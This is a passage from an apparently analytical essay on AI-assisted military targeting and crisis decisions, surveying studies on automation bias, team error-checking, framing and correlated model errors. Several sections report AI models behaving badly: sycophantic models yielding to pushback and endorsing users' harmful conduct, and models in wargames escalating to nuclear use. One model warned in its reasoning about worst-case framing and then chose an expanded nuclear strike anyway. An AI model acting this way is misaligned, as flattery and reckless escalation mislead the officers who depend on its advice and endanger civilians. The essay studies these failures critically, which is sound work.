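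These two exceptions suggest what a military display should preserve. If the summary for Depot 14 had linked to the old report and shown its date, a reader could have questioned the word "recent" without knowing anything about language models. A reader could also have noticed an inconsistency if the summary had mentioned both an active garage and several passes over an empty yard. Software that smooths such conflicts out of a draft makes it easier to read but removes a sign of a possible error.

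*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) also found that users generally overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers when they read its standard explanations. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording was changed to match the model's internal confidence, users became better at judging which answers were likely to be right. "This may be a launcher" can therefore be more useful than a confident paragraph, provided that the model is in fact less reliable when it says "may".

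These experiments used members of the public and mostly civilian questions. Trained analysts may notice weak reasons that a layperson would miss, or they may trust familiar military language too quickly. Broader evidence gives little reason to expect that explanations alone will fix the problem. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant sign that explanations or confidence displays changed how human-AI pairs performed compared with the better of the two working alone.

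### Making people think before they see the answer

Designers can also change when advice appears. Cognitive forcing adds a step that interrupts a quick, automatic response, such as asking users to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice. Users can then compare the advice with their own judgement, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ways of presenting AI advice. They asked 199 participants to make meals healthier by replacing ingredients, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice compared with showing an answer and an explanation. People who generally enjoyed effortful thinking benefited more, and participants gave the lowest ratings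 to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

A military buyer who relied on user satisfaction could therefore reject the version that caught the most errors. Another drawback is that people who commit to an answer may defend it against good advice, as some of the West Point cadets may have done.

The method also requires time and evidence that a person can examine directly. An analyst preparing a list weeks before a war could study the unlabelled image of Depot 14 and write down what she saw before turning on the software's boxes. A Patriot crew with less than a minute could not do this for every contact, so it would have to practise the comparison beforehand on cases in which the software was wrong.

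## Whether a team catches an error or passes it on

An analyst can also compare the software's labels with a colleague's judgement, and armed forces rely heavily on colleagues to catch each other's mistakes. Two people watching the same gauge should be more likely than one to notice a fault. A lawyer and an image analyst may each know something the other doesn't.

The National Research Council's *Human Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014) describes another benefit. Members of a good team notice when a colleague is overloaded or reaching the limit of what they know. The others can then slow down, add a check or rely more on someone else.

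*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 report by the US National Academies, says that the most successful tactical military teams observed in training communicated clearly, helped one another and took on extra tasks when needed. Johnson's *Human Error and Group Work* quotes research finding that airline captains whose crews made fewer errors voiced more plans, and asked for and used more information. Neither finding shows that communication prevented errors, because a capable crew may have more time to talk.

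Accident reports also give a poor idea of how often teams succeed, because they leave out the errors that crews caught. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study that instead used airlines' internal safety-reporting programmes and found evidence that pilots are important to safety. To find out what a second person adds, researchers need to give the same task to pairs and to people working alone.

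### Two people and one fallible monitor

The psychologists who tested students in a flight simulator ran a second experiment, which compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs (Skitka, *Automation*, a report to NASA). The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. As before, their instruments were accurate, and a computer gave them prompts that they knew could be wrong. Over four simulated flights, the computer failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

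In each pair, one student flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

Students working alone or in pairs missed an average of 1.85 out of six events and followed an average of 3.25 out of six wrong instructions. Adding a second person, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, and telling students that they must verify made no statistically significant difference to either number. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced the number of wrong instructions followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not reduce missed events.

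Rough arithmetic rules out a large benefit from the second person, though the experiment was too small to rule out a slight one. If the members of each pair had watched independently and every event had been equally easy to miss, an overall average of 1.85 misses would imply about 2.6 for individuals and 1.1 for pairs. Given how much the scores varied, an experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected that gap of 1.5 events, but it could easily have overlooked a gap of half an event.

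The multiplication problems may explain part of the result, since a co-pilot with nothing else to do might have noticed more. But reviewers in a military headquarters also have other work. In a parallel NASA study with pilots, two-person crews made the same kinds of error. Nobody in that study flew alone, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped. Skitka's journal article *Automation bias and errors* (2000) reports the main results.

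### Facts that only one person knows

Pairs in the simulator had the same instruments, so neither student had information the other lacked. The specialists on a targeting staff have different information, which should give the staff an advantage if they share it.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups share information that only some members have. Groups of four students chose among three fictional candidates for student president, one of whom had the most good qualities overall. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member read about only some of that candidate's good qualities, so another candidate looked better to most members. Together, the members of each group still had all the information they needed, but only about 18% of these groups chose the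 best candidate.

A variation on Depot 14 shows how this can happen. Three officers meet to decide whether the shed is a launcher garage. All three know that the image shows long vehicles and that the database lists a military site, and both facts suggest a launcher garage. Each officer also knows a different fact that suggests otherwise. The first knows that earlier satellite passes showed an empty yard, the second knows that nobody has picked up military radio traffic there, and the third knows that the port has been hiring heavy cranes.

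Each officer arrives with two facts for a garage and one against, but together they have two for and three against. If every fact counts equally, the combined evidence is against a garage.

Suppose each officer has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that all three officers know will come up unless all three leave it out, so its chance is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 78%. A fact that only one officer knows has a 40% chance. Each officer has only a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance of hearing both of the facts she lacks. The officers will probably spend much of the meeting telling one another what they already know, and leave more confident because their colleagues agreed.

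Nobody in this example hides anything or defers to anyone. The officer who knows about the cranes may not mention them because she doesn't realise they are relevant to the image. She also arrives thinking the site is military, so her one contrary fact may seem minor.

Later research supports the finding. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies and found that groups discussed shared information far more than unshared information. Groups whose members each had only part of the information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had all of it. Most such studies use students or other civilians who have just met.

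Clearly assigned roles may help military staffs catch errors. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, found that groups brought up more unshared information when everyone knew who was the expert on what. A staff officer usually knows who handles intelligence and who handles civilian harm. That helps when she knows which question to ask, but at Depot 14 the lawyer had no reason to ask the collection planners about an empty yard, because she had read in the summary that the garage was active.

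### Expecting someone else to check

The analyst at Depot 14 and the later reviewers may have relied on each other to catch mistakes. Each might have checked more carefully if they had been the only reviewer.

Psychologists call the loss of effort in groups social loafing. Skitka's report cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a computer screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

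Something similar can happen when the other reviewer is a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean Back or Lean In?*, asked 42 people to find defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received images on which a robot had already marked the defects it found. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

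The people who followed the robot were more likely than the comparison group to miss a defect, because they knew the robot had already checked the board and they had seen its marks. This is a compounding error in the strict sense. Combining people with the robot could still be useful, because the robot found most of the defects by itself.

Both groups looked at almost all of each board, took their time and said they had tried hard. The researchers concluded that people working after the robot probably looked less attentively. If the same is true of military reviewers, an officer could spend a full minute on every nomination and sincerely believe she had checked it, without having looked attentively. Rules that set a minimum review time would not solve that problem.

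An earlier simulator experiment by Skitka offers weaker evidence for the same idea. Afterwards, she asked the students whether the computer had let them offload responsibility. Those who agreed more strongly had made more errors of both kinds, but students who had made many errors may have used this answer as an excuse.

A colleague's presence can also make people work harder. Skitka discusses a theory that an audience strengthens whatever a person is already inclined to do. An officer who habitually checks the original image might check more carefully with a colleague beside her, while one who habitually accepts the label might accept it faster. A second reviewer would then help most when the first already has good habits.

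### The first opinion and the senior one

In a meeting, people hear one another's conclusions before they give their own. This can mislead a group even when everyone reasons well.

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, used two urns to study the problem. Urn A held two light balls and one dark, and urn B held two dark and one light. The experimenters chose an urn at random. Each participant then drew one ball in private, put it back and announced which urn they thought it came from.

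Suppose the first two people draw light balls and say "A". The third draws a dark ball, but she can infer that the first two drew light ones, so the evidence still favours A and she says "A" too. The fourth person learns nothing from this answer, because the third would have said "A" whatever she drew. Everyone after the fourth is in the same position. The group can become unanimous based on only two draws, even though several people drew dark balls that nobody else knows about.

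If the urn is really B, the first two people will both draw light balls 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the time, and the whole group will probably be wrong. In the experiment, runs of this kind formed in 41 of the 56 rounds where earlier answers made one possible. The participants were students paid for correct answers.

An early opinion at Depot 14 could have the same effect. If two officers say that the vehicles are launchers, a third may reasonably keep her doubts to herself. She could prevent the run by saying "I lean towards launchers because you both do, but my own evidence points the other way". Participants in the urn experiment could not do this because they could announce only a guess.

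Rank makes it socially harder to disagree. The National Academies' *Workload Transition* suggests that a military chain of command could help information move reliably under stress or stop people from interacting effectively. In a clear hierarchy, an officer knows whom to inform, but she may be less willing to contradict that person.

Shively, Lachter and colleagues explain that airlines adopted crew resource management, a form of teamwork training, after accidents in which the crew was at fault. It teaches pilots to seek colleagues' opinions and make use of their abilities. But crew members still often stay silent. In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline about times when they had thought they should speak up about safety. They had stayed silent in about half of those cases. These were civilians' recollections, and they don't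 show how often silence led to an error.

Many people would call all of these failures groupthink, but the narrower explanations are easier to test because researchers can control who knows which facts and who speaks first. Irving Janis, an American psychologist, popularised the term in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He argued that members of close-knit groups suppress their doubts to preserve agreement, and used the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba as a leading example. Janis chose several decisions that he already knew had gone badly, which makes it easy to find faults in how people reached them. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, found little support for the full theory. Kramer (1998), in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, used newer historical evidence to argue that political calculation explained those decisions better.

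### When one member is a machine

An AI system could help with some of these problems. It can read far more reports than any officer, it has no career to protect, and it could bring up the empty yard without being asked. The National Academies' 2022 report examined, for the US military, the separate question of whether adding an AI system makes a team better.

The report's committee defined a team as a group whose members have different roles and rely on one another to reach a common goal. People who each report to a superior and receive orders separately are not a team in this sense. Some researchers, including the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, object to calling AI a teammate because the word may lead users to expect too much of it. The committee kept the word but said that it does not imply equal ability, responsibility or authority.

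A National Academies committee concluded that people and AI together would not outperform either alone unless people could understand and predict what the AI does, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from what it provides, and control it in time. This was the committee's judgement, not the result of an experiment. The committee also found that nobody had developed computational models of human-AI teams or measured which features of a team matter most.

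Under the committee's definition, good teamwork can conflict with good checking. Colleagues who share a picture of the situation can anticipate one another's needs and coordinate quickly. But if that picture is wrong, they may all make the same mistake, such as expecting rocket launchers that aren't there. The officers who report separately to a commander are a poor team by this definition, but their mistakes may be less alike.

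The National Academies chapter *HSI Processes and Measures of Human-AI Team Collaboration and Performance* (2022) found little research on how to keep a team effective near the limits of its AI's abilities. It warns that an image model trained on older pictures may become less accurate when a force uses it in a new region. It also cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. An AI system's test score may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will perform with a particular staff in a new place.

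### Several officers, one model

Users of the same platform may consult the same AI model separately and then meet to compare conclusions. If the model's answers to two officers rest on the same label, the officers' agreement is no stronger evidence than a single report.

This can make a group less accurate even if the model is more accurate than any member of the group. Suppose three analysts each identify vehicles correctly 84% of the time, make unrelated mistakes and decide by majority vote. The group is right when at least two of them are, which happens in about 93% of cases (0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16).

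Now each analyst consults the same program, which is right 90% of the time, and adopts its answer. Each analyst's accuracy rises from 84% to 90%, but the group's falls from 93% to 90%. The votes are also always unanimous, so the commander no longer sees the split votes that might have warned of a difficult case.

Real analysts don't make completely unrelated mistakes, and they don't adopt every answer a program gives. The example also leaves out cases where a program is so accurate that a group should usually follow it. A program that was right 97% of the time would beat the majority vote of the same three analysts.

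Using several models may provide less protection than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. An officer who checks one model against another gains some protection, but less than she would from a source with different evidence.

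Few experiments have tested groups of people with AI advice. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared how groups and individuals used AI recommendations to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI's recommendation more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation. The participants were civilians, but the result goes against the hope that discussion alone makes people more critical of software.

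Studies of productive tasks are more encouraging. In an experiment reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025), 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas. Individuals with AI produced work about as good as that of two-person teams without it, and teams with AI were the most likely to produce exceptional ideas. These results don't show that one officer with AI can replace two at catching errors, because the experiment measured the quality of proposals, and a proposal can be excellent without anyone having had to catch a false statement in it.

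Groups of AI systems can also fail to pool their information. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, adapted the student-president problem for language models and gave each model only part of the information. Groups of GPT-4.1 models often failed to combine it, as the students had. Some other models did better, and models released since may do better still. A staff that connects several AI agents may therefore find that their exchange doesn't bring out a missing fact.

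### Correcting the wrong decision

A team that misses an error may still learn from the result if it can work out what went wrong. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* examined this with a naval battle game in which each player had two AI advisers. The study, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, analysed the games of 26 adult video game players and did not describe any of them as military personnel.

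Each player commanded five aircraft in games of up to seven minutes. Every minute, one adviser recommended how many to send to defend the player's carrier, and the other how many to send to attack the enemy's. The player had 30 seconds to decide. The final score depended on the damage to both carriers. Players completed six games, so they had several chances to change their approach.

Timing mattered most in defence. An aircraft stayed active for at most two minutes after launch, so players who sent several at once could soon run short. Players scored best when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. The attack adviser recommended attacking early, which had less effect on the score.

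After a bad game, players who had attacked early often dropped the attack adviser's approach and switched to attacking late. Many did so without changing how they defended, which was the more important part of their play. The researchers suggest that players saw a loss as a sign of too little defence, and so held aircraft back from the attack.

Players also became more cautious overall after heavy losses. The researchers found no reliable difference between how players changed after milder losses and how they changed after a win.

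The researchers call this biased blame, but they inferred it from the players' moves. They had asked players what they thought of each adviser's suggestions, but did not analyse the answers for this study. They identified the best strategy from the scores, without proving that no better one existed. With only six games to learn from, a player who held back the attack after a loss may have been testing a sensible idea.

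Every player had two advisers and learned the score only at the end, so the experiment cannot show that either feature caused the misplaced corrections. That would require a comparison with players who had one adviser, or who saw the effect of each decision immediately. Researchers would also need to have several people play together to learn whether discussion helps a group find the decision that went wrong.

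## Whether the framing of a question shapes the answer and how it is read

In the naval game, the researchers decided what the score measured. A military staff has to decide for itself what counts as a good result, and that decision affects the questions it later asks its software.

Framing can enter a decision at three levels. The strategic aim defines success, which might mean destroying launchers or ending attacks on shipping. The description of the situation covers who the adversary is and what it is likely to do. The query is the request made to a program or an analyst. In the Depot 14 case, the aim was to destroy launchers, the staff described the enemy as an army that hides them in its old garages, and the query asked for images of every such garage. Rewording the query would have been of limited help while the staff still believed that description.

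Researchers can test the effect of wording by rerunning a query thousands of times with different phrasing, or by giving two groups different descriptions of the same crisis. The evidence about strategic aims is mostly interpretation, because the same war can't be fought again with different aims.

### Strikes as a measure of success

Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the Iran war went wrong in its aims. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes him as saying that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Feldstein argues that militaries use targeting systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. These systems do not assess whether hitting more targets faster will achieve the purpose of the war. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he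 used the word "scale" to describe what was new in Iran, since armies had already used AI targeting in Ukraine, Gaza and Lebanon.

Official accounts of the war relied heavily on counts. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House tally, by type, of the targets struck in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air-defence sites. In July, Admiral Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that little remained on the target list, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz.

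Two weeks into the war, ChinaTalk's podcast episode *Iran* compared the count, then at 6,000, to the body counts of the Vietnam War. US commanders in Vietnam reported enemy dead as a sign of progress, which encouraged inflated figures and revealed little about whether the enemy would give up. The episode also discussed how Maven can produce huge lists of targets "without a theory of victory".

A strike count can also hide individual errors. After the strike on Depot 14, the count of destroyed launcher garages goes up by one. If the staff instead tracked how many rockets the enemy fired each day, the strike would not change the figure, and somebody might ask why.

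The aim also affects how long people spend checking each target. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* calculates that hitting about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks left just under three minutes for each, and that a US Air Force goal of 1,000 an hour would leave less than four seconds. Like the 86-second figure for the first day, these averages ignore work done in parallel or before the war. But if superiors judge a staff by the number of targets it clears, spending longer on an old photograph makes the staff's performance look worse.

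One difficulty for Feldstein's argument is that the United States had the same trouble without AI. O'Connor points out that it had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but that shifting objectives contributed to indecisive results. Leaders may also have understood that strikes are not the same as victory, and quoted the numbers because they sounded good. To show that software contributed to the confusion, a historian would need records of how leaders chose their aims. These might show, for example, that a staff whose strategy had stalled asked for another thousand targets because Maven could supply them by morning.

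*In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, offers a different explanation. Marcus suggests that AI was useful for operations but poor at strategy, because language models lack a deep understanding of the world and do badly in new situations. He calls this a "hot take" and only presumes that leaders used AI for strategy. If they never asked it whether the war would succeed, how well it could have answered made no difference.

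### Asking for proof that a house is hostile

Andrew Moore, a former director of AI at Google Cloud, became Central Command's first AI adviser in April 2023 (CENTCOM, *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore*, 2023). He has since described how a badly framed query could lead to a strike on the wrong house. The Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state news outlet, retold his example in Persian and credited the Fars news agency. Both outlets had an interest in making American targeting look reckless, and the retelling mixes Moore's example with their own analysis.

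In one example, someone in the military becomes suspicious of a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may have a military connection. He asks an AI system to find evidence for this idea instead of testing it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that seem to support him, but the house may still be the wrong target.

All of those items could be true. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* recounts a different kind of error, in which a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in the spring of 2026. Moore's system does what the user asked, and the fault is that the user asked for only one side.

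A calculation with hypothetical figures shows how little such a search may prove. Suppose military personnel have the same suspicion about 1,000 houses and are right about 100 of them, so each suspicion has a 10% chance of being right before the search. When they ask for supporting evidence, the system finds some for 95% of the hostile houses and 80% of the ordinary ones, because pickups also park outside ordinary houses, and the people there also make phone calls and receive visitors.

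| | System returns support | System returns no support |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile houses | 95 | 5 |
| 900 ordinary houses | 720 | 180 |

The system returns support for 815 houses, of which 95 are hostile, so the suspicion should rise only from 10% to about 12%. The rise is small because the system is only about 1.19 times as likely to return support for a hostile house as for an ordinary one (0.95 ÷ 0.80).

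A user who sees thousands of items will probably take them for much stronger evidence than they are. If he assumes the system is four times as likely to find such support for a hostile house as for an ordinary one, his estimate that the house is hostile rises to 31%. That would be correct only if the system found support for about 24% of ordinary houses instead of 80%.

In this example, the user would learn more if the search found no support. Only 5 of the 185 houses without support are hostile, so an empty result should lower his suspicion from 10% to about 3%. Finding support gives him little reason to change his mind, because the search nearly always finds some.

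Suppose a second officer asks the same system for evidence that the house is an ordinary home. The system finds such evidence for 95% of ordinary houses and 80% of hostile ones. She was 90% sure that the house was ordinary, and should now be about 91% sure. Each officer has a long list of supporting evidence. If the two searches are independent, their results cancel out exactly, and the chance that the house is hostile is still 10%.

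The number 15,000 means little without a comparison. If the same request about the house next door returned 14,000 items, the user would have learned mainly that the system holds a lot of data about the street. The Young Journalists Club points out that many of the items may repeat one original report, which adds to the problem of counting one source several times.

One-sided searches are sometimes reasonable. An analyst who looks first for signs of a launcher may find a clear photograph of one, which would settle the matter much faster than a balanced survey of the neighbourhood. A one-sided search is more likely to mislead when the evidence is weak and plentiful, as records of vehicles, calls and movements often are.

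### Models that side with the user

Moore's system could mislead an officer even if it had no tendency to flatter him, because he asked for one side and received it. Sycophancy can have a similar effect when he asks a neutral question but reveals what he thinks. If he writes, "I'm fairly sure this is a launcher site. What do you make of it?", a sycophantic model is more likely to agree than if he had asked only the question.

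Part of the cause is how developers train language models. They often ask people to compare answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Training on those preferences can therefore reward agreement.

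*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked three models mathematical and medical questions and then challenged their answers. The models changed their answers to fit the challenge in about 58% of cases. The new answer was correct in about 44% of all cases and wrong in about 15%. A model that never gave way would be no better as an adviser, because the user is sometimes right. The danger is that when a model changes its answer after an officer pushes back, he cannot tell whether it did so because he was right or only because he objected.

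Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that when people described their own behaviour, the 11 models tested endorsed it about 50% more often than human respondents did, including in cases that involved deception or harm. Participants in the experiments rated the sycophantic replies as better and placed more trust in the models that gave them. Satisfaction ratings would therefore be a poor guide for a military buyer here too.

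Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, ran an experiment that comes close to Moore's example. They had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule about number sequences with help from an AI. A language model with no instruction to flatter anyone made people less likely to discover the rule and more confident, about as much as a model told to be sycophantic. People who saw examples drawn at random from those that fit the rule discovered it about five times as often. The researchers also showed mathematically that even a perfectly rational person grows more confident, without getting nearer the truth, if someone selects evidence to match her current theory and she doesn't allow for the selection.

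None of these studies tested military staff or classified software, and developers have since replaced most of the models involved. In GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, says the US military knows that AI is prone to sycophancy and escalation but does "not yet have sufficient fixes". This is a well-informed reporter's judgement, but she gives no figure for how often these problems occur. Marcus worries that senior leaders might succumb to flattery from AI, but he has no evidence that any of them did.

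### How people read the answer and take on its bias

Framing also affects the person who reads the output. In the classic demonstration, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), students chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. Other students saw the same outcomes described as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme and a one-third chance that nobody would die under the second. Only 22% of them chose the certain option.

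A targeting display could create the same problem. "A 90% chance of no civilian harm" and "a 10% chance of civilian harm" mean the same thing, but a commander may find it easier to approve a strike described the first way, even if the software's estimate is accurate.

People can also absorb an AI's bias through repeated use. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, studied this in experiments with 1,401 people in total. In one experiment, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more happy or more sad on average. The first participants answered "sad" about 53% of the time, although "sad" was correct only half the time.

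The researchers then trained an image model on those answers, and it answered "sad" about 65% of the time, a larger bias than the small one the people had shown. The people's answers were noisy, and when a model cannot predict a person's answer from the faces, it can raise its score by guessing the more common answer.

New participants then did the same task with the model. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the model's, and could change their own. When the model disagreed, they changed their answers about a third of the time. They also began to answer "sad" more often before they saw the model's response, from about half the time to about 56%. Participants in a comparison group saw another person's answers instead. They changed their own about 11% of the time when that person disagreed, and did not become noticeably more biased.

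This is the best evidence so far that a machine can amplify a human error and pass it on to other people. The same could happen with a military vision model trained by analysts who labelled unclear vehicles as launchers slightly too often. The result also exposes a weakness in asking analysts to record their own judgement before they see the software's. That step prevents the software's label for the current image from influencing an analyst, but she may already have picked up the software's bias from the last few hundred images.

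The same research found that people who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate. The faces were ambiguous and appeared for half a second, and participants had little reason to care about any one answer. An analyst with a minute to look, a sharper image and an older photograph for comparison might resist the bias better.

### Language models in simulated crises

The description of the adversary is the level of framing most likely to go unquestioned, because everyone on a staff may share it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties in his experience "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up this kind of error. The crew of the Vincennes made such an error without modern AI when they expected an attack by an Iranian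 fighter.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) tested how five language models respond to different descriptions of a conflict. In each run, eight copies of the same model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to a nuclear attack. Each run opened with a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack.

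All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, even after the neutral opening. Arms races developed, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. A model's training also mattered a great deal, and the worst results came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Models played every country in that game, so it could not show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by having 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and having language models play the same crisis separately. Overall, the models' choices were broadly similar to the experts'. But the models could be more aggressive, and their responses changed significantly when the researchers changed the scenario.

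The models' choices differed surprisingly little whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. When a model had to write out a discussion between team members before deciding, the team members showed what Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony". A staff that asked one model to argue several sides of a question might therefore get very little disagreement.

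### A deadline and a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, tested models newer than those of 2024: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games, with 329 turns in all, in which two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other side's move. They then announced an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Neither could see the other's choice until both had made one.

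The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each one a score to measure escalation. Nuclear posturing scored 175, a threat of strategic nuclear attack 850 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The models received only descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

Twelve of the 21 games had a stated deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, its median peak was 900, and it won six of eight. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Claude Sonnet 4's median peak was around 850 under both conditions. A staff that tested only Claude could have concluded that deadlines don't matter.

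In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "existential framing and time pressure" could push its assessments towards the worst case. Six turns later, on its final move, it chose an expanded nuclear campaign. A model can therefore produce a correct warning about framing and still choose the action that the warning should have prevented. Similarly, the caveats in a drafted assessment might reassure a commander without having affected the recommendation.

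None of the models chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when they were losing. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more severe one to simulate accidents.

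Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from the rest of the scenario. The number of games is also small. Every game had to end with a winner, so a model that escalates at the last moment to avoid losing may be responding to how the game defines success. A real government can accept a bad settlement and remain in power, and a staff could include that option when it describes the aim.

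### The same crisis asked in different ways

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on written scenarios rather than in an interactive game, which allowed a more controlled comparison. International relations experts wrote the 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and whether the text contained extra sentences. Eight models answered each version five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

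The extra sentences in the escalation scenarios described the crisis as a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. They made three of the eight models choose to threaten or use nuclear weapons more often. Because the sentences always appeared together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the described threat from that of the suggested strike. It would be useful to know which has more influence on the model, since a planner could write that the nation's survival is at stake without listing a nuclear strike as an option.

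Across all versions, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons at rates ranging from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. The scenarios had no correct answers, so the researchers could not tell whether this was bias or a reasonable reading of how North Korea differs from France.

The models' answers also varied when the same question was repeated. When researchers ran each escalation prompt five times, all five runs produced the same choice only 43% of the time, although the researchers shuffled the order of the options between runs, which may explain some of the variation. So if two staffs describe a crisis differently and get different advice, they might have got different advice even from identical descriptions. To tell whether the wording caused the difference, they would have to ask each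 version many times, which is unlikely when a commander wants an answer before the next briefing.

Even the language of a query can affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a contest over a resource between two invented countries, in which a model advised the only one with nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds were the same every time, and the model chose one action in the tenth, so only the language of the prompt varied. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Allied staffs who use the same model in different languages could receive different advice about the same facts.

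Instructions can also make a model less aggressive. In the wargame study *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), models played countries that could again choose actions ranging from peaceful to nuclear. The researchers tried prompting the model to reflect on de-escalation before acting, and lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Each change cut violent escalation by more than 80% and posturing by more than 40%.

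With the reflection prompt, nuclear actions fell to zero, but they had already been rare, at about 0.08 per country per game, or one in 400 actions. The larger fall in violent actions is better evidence of the prompt's effect. It means some of the aggression in these simulations came from settings and instructions that a user can change. It also shows how easily someone could make a model more aggressive. But a model that always recommends restraint would be a poor adviser to a country that really is about to be attacked.

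### From a simulated leader to an advised officer

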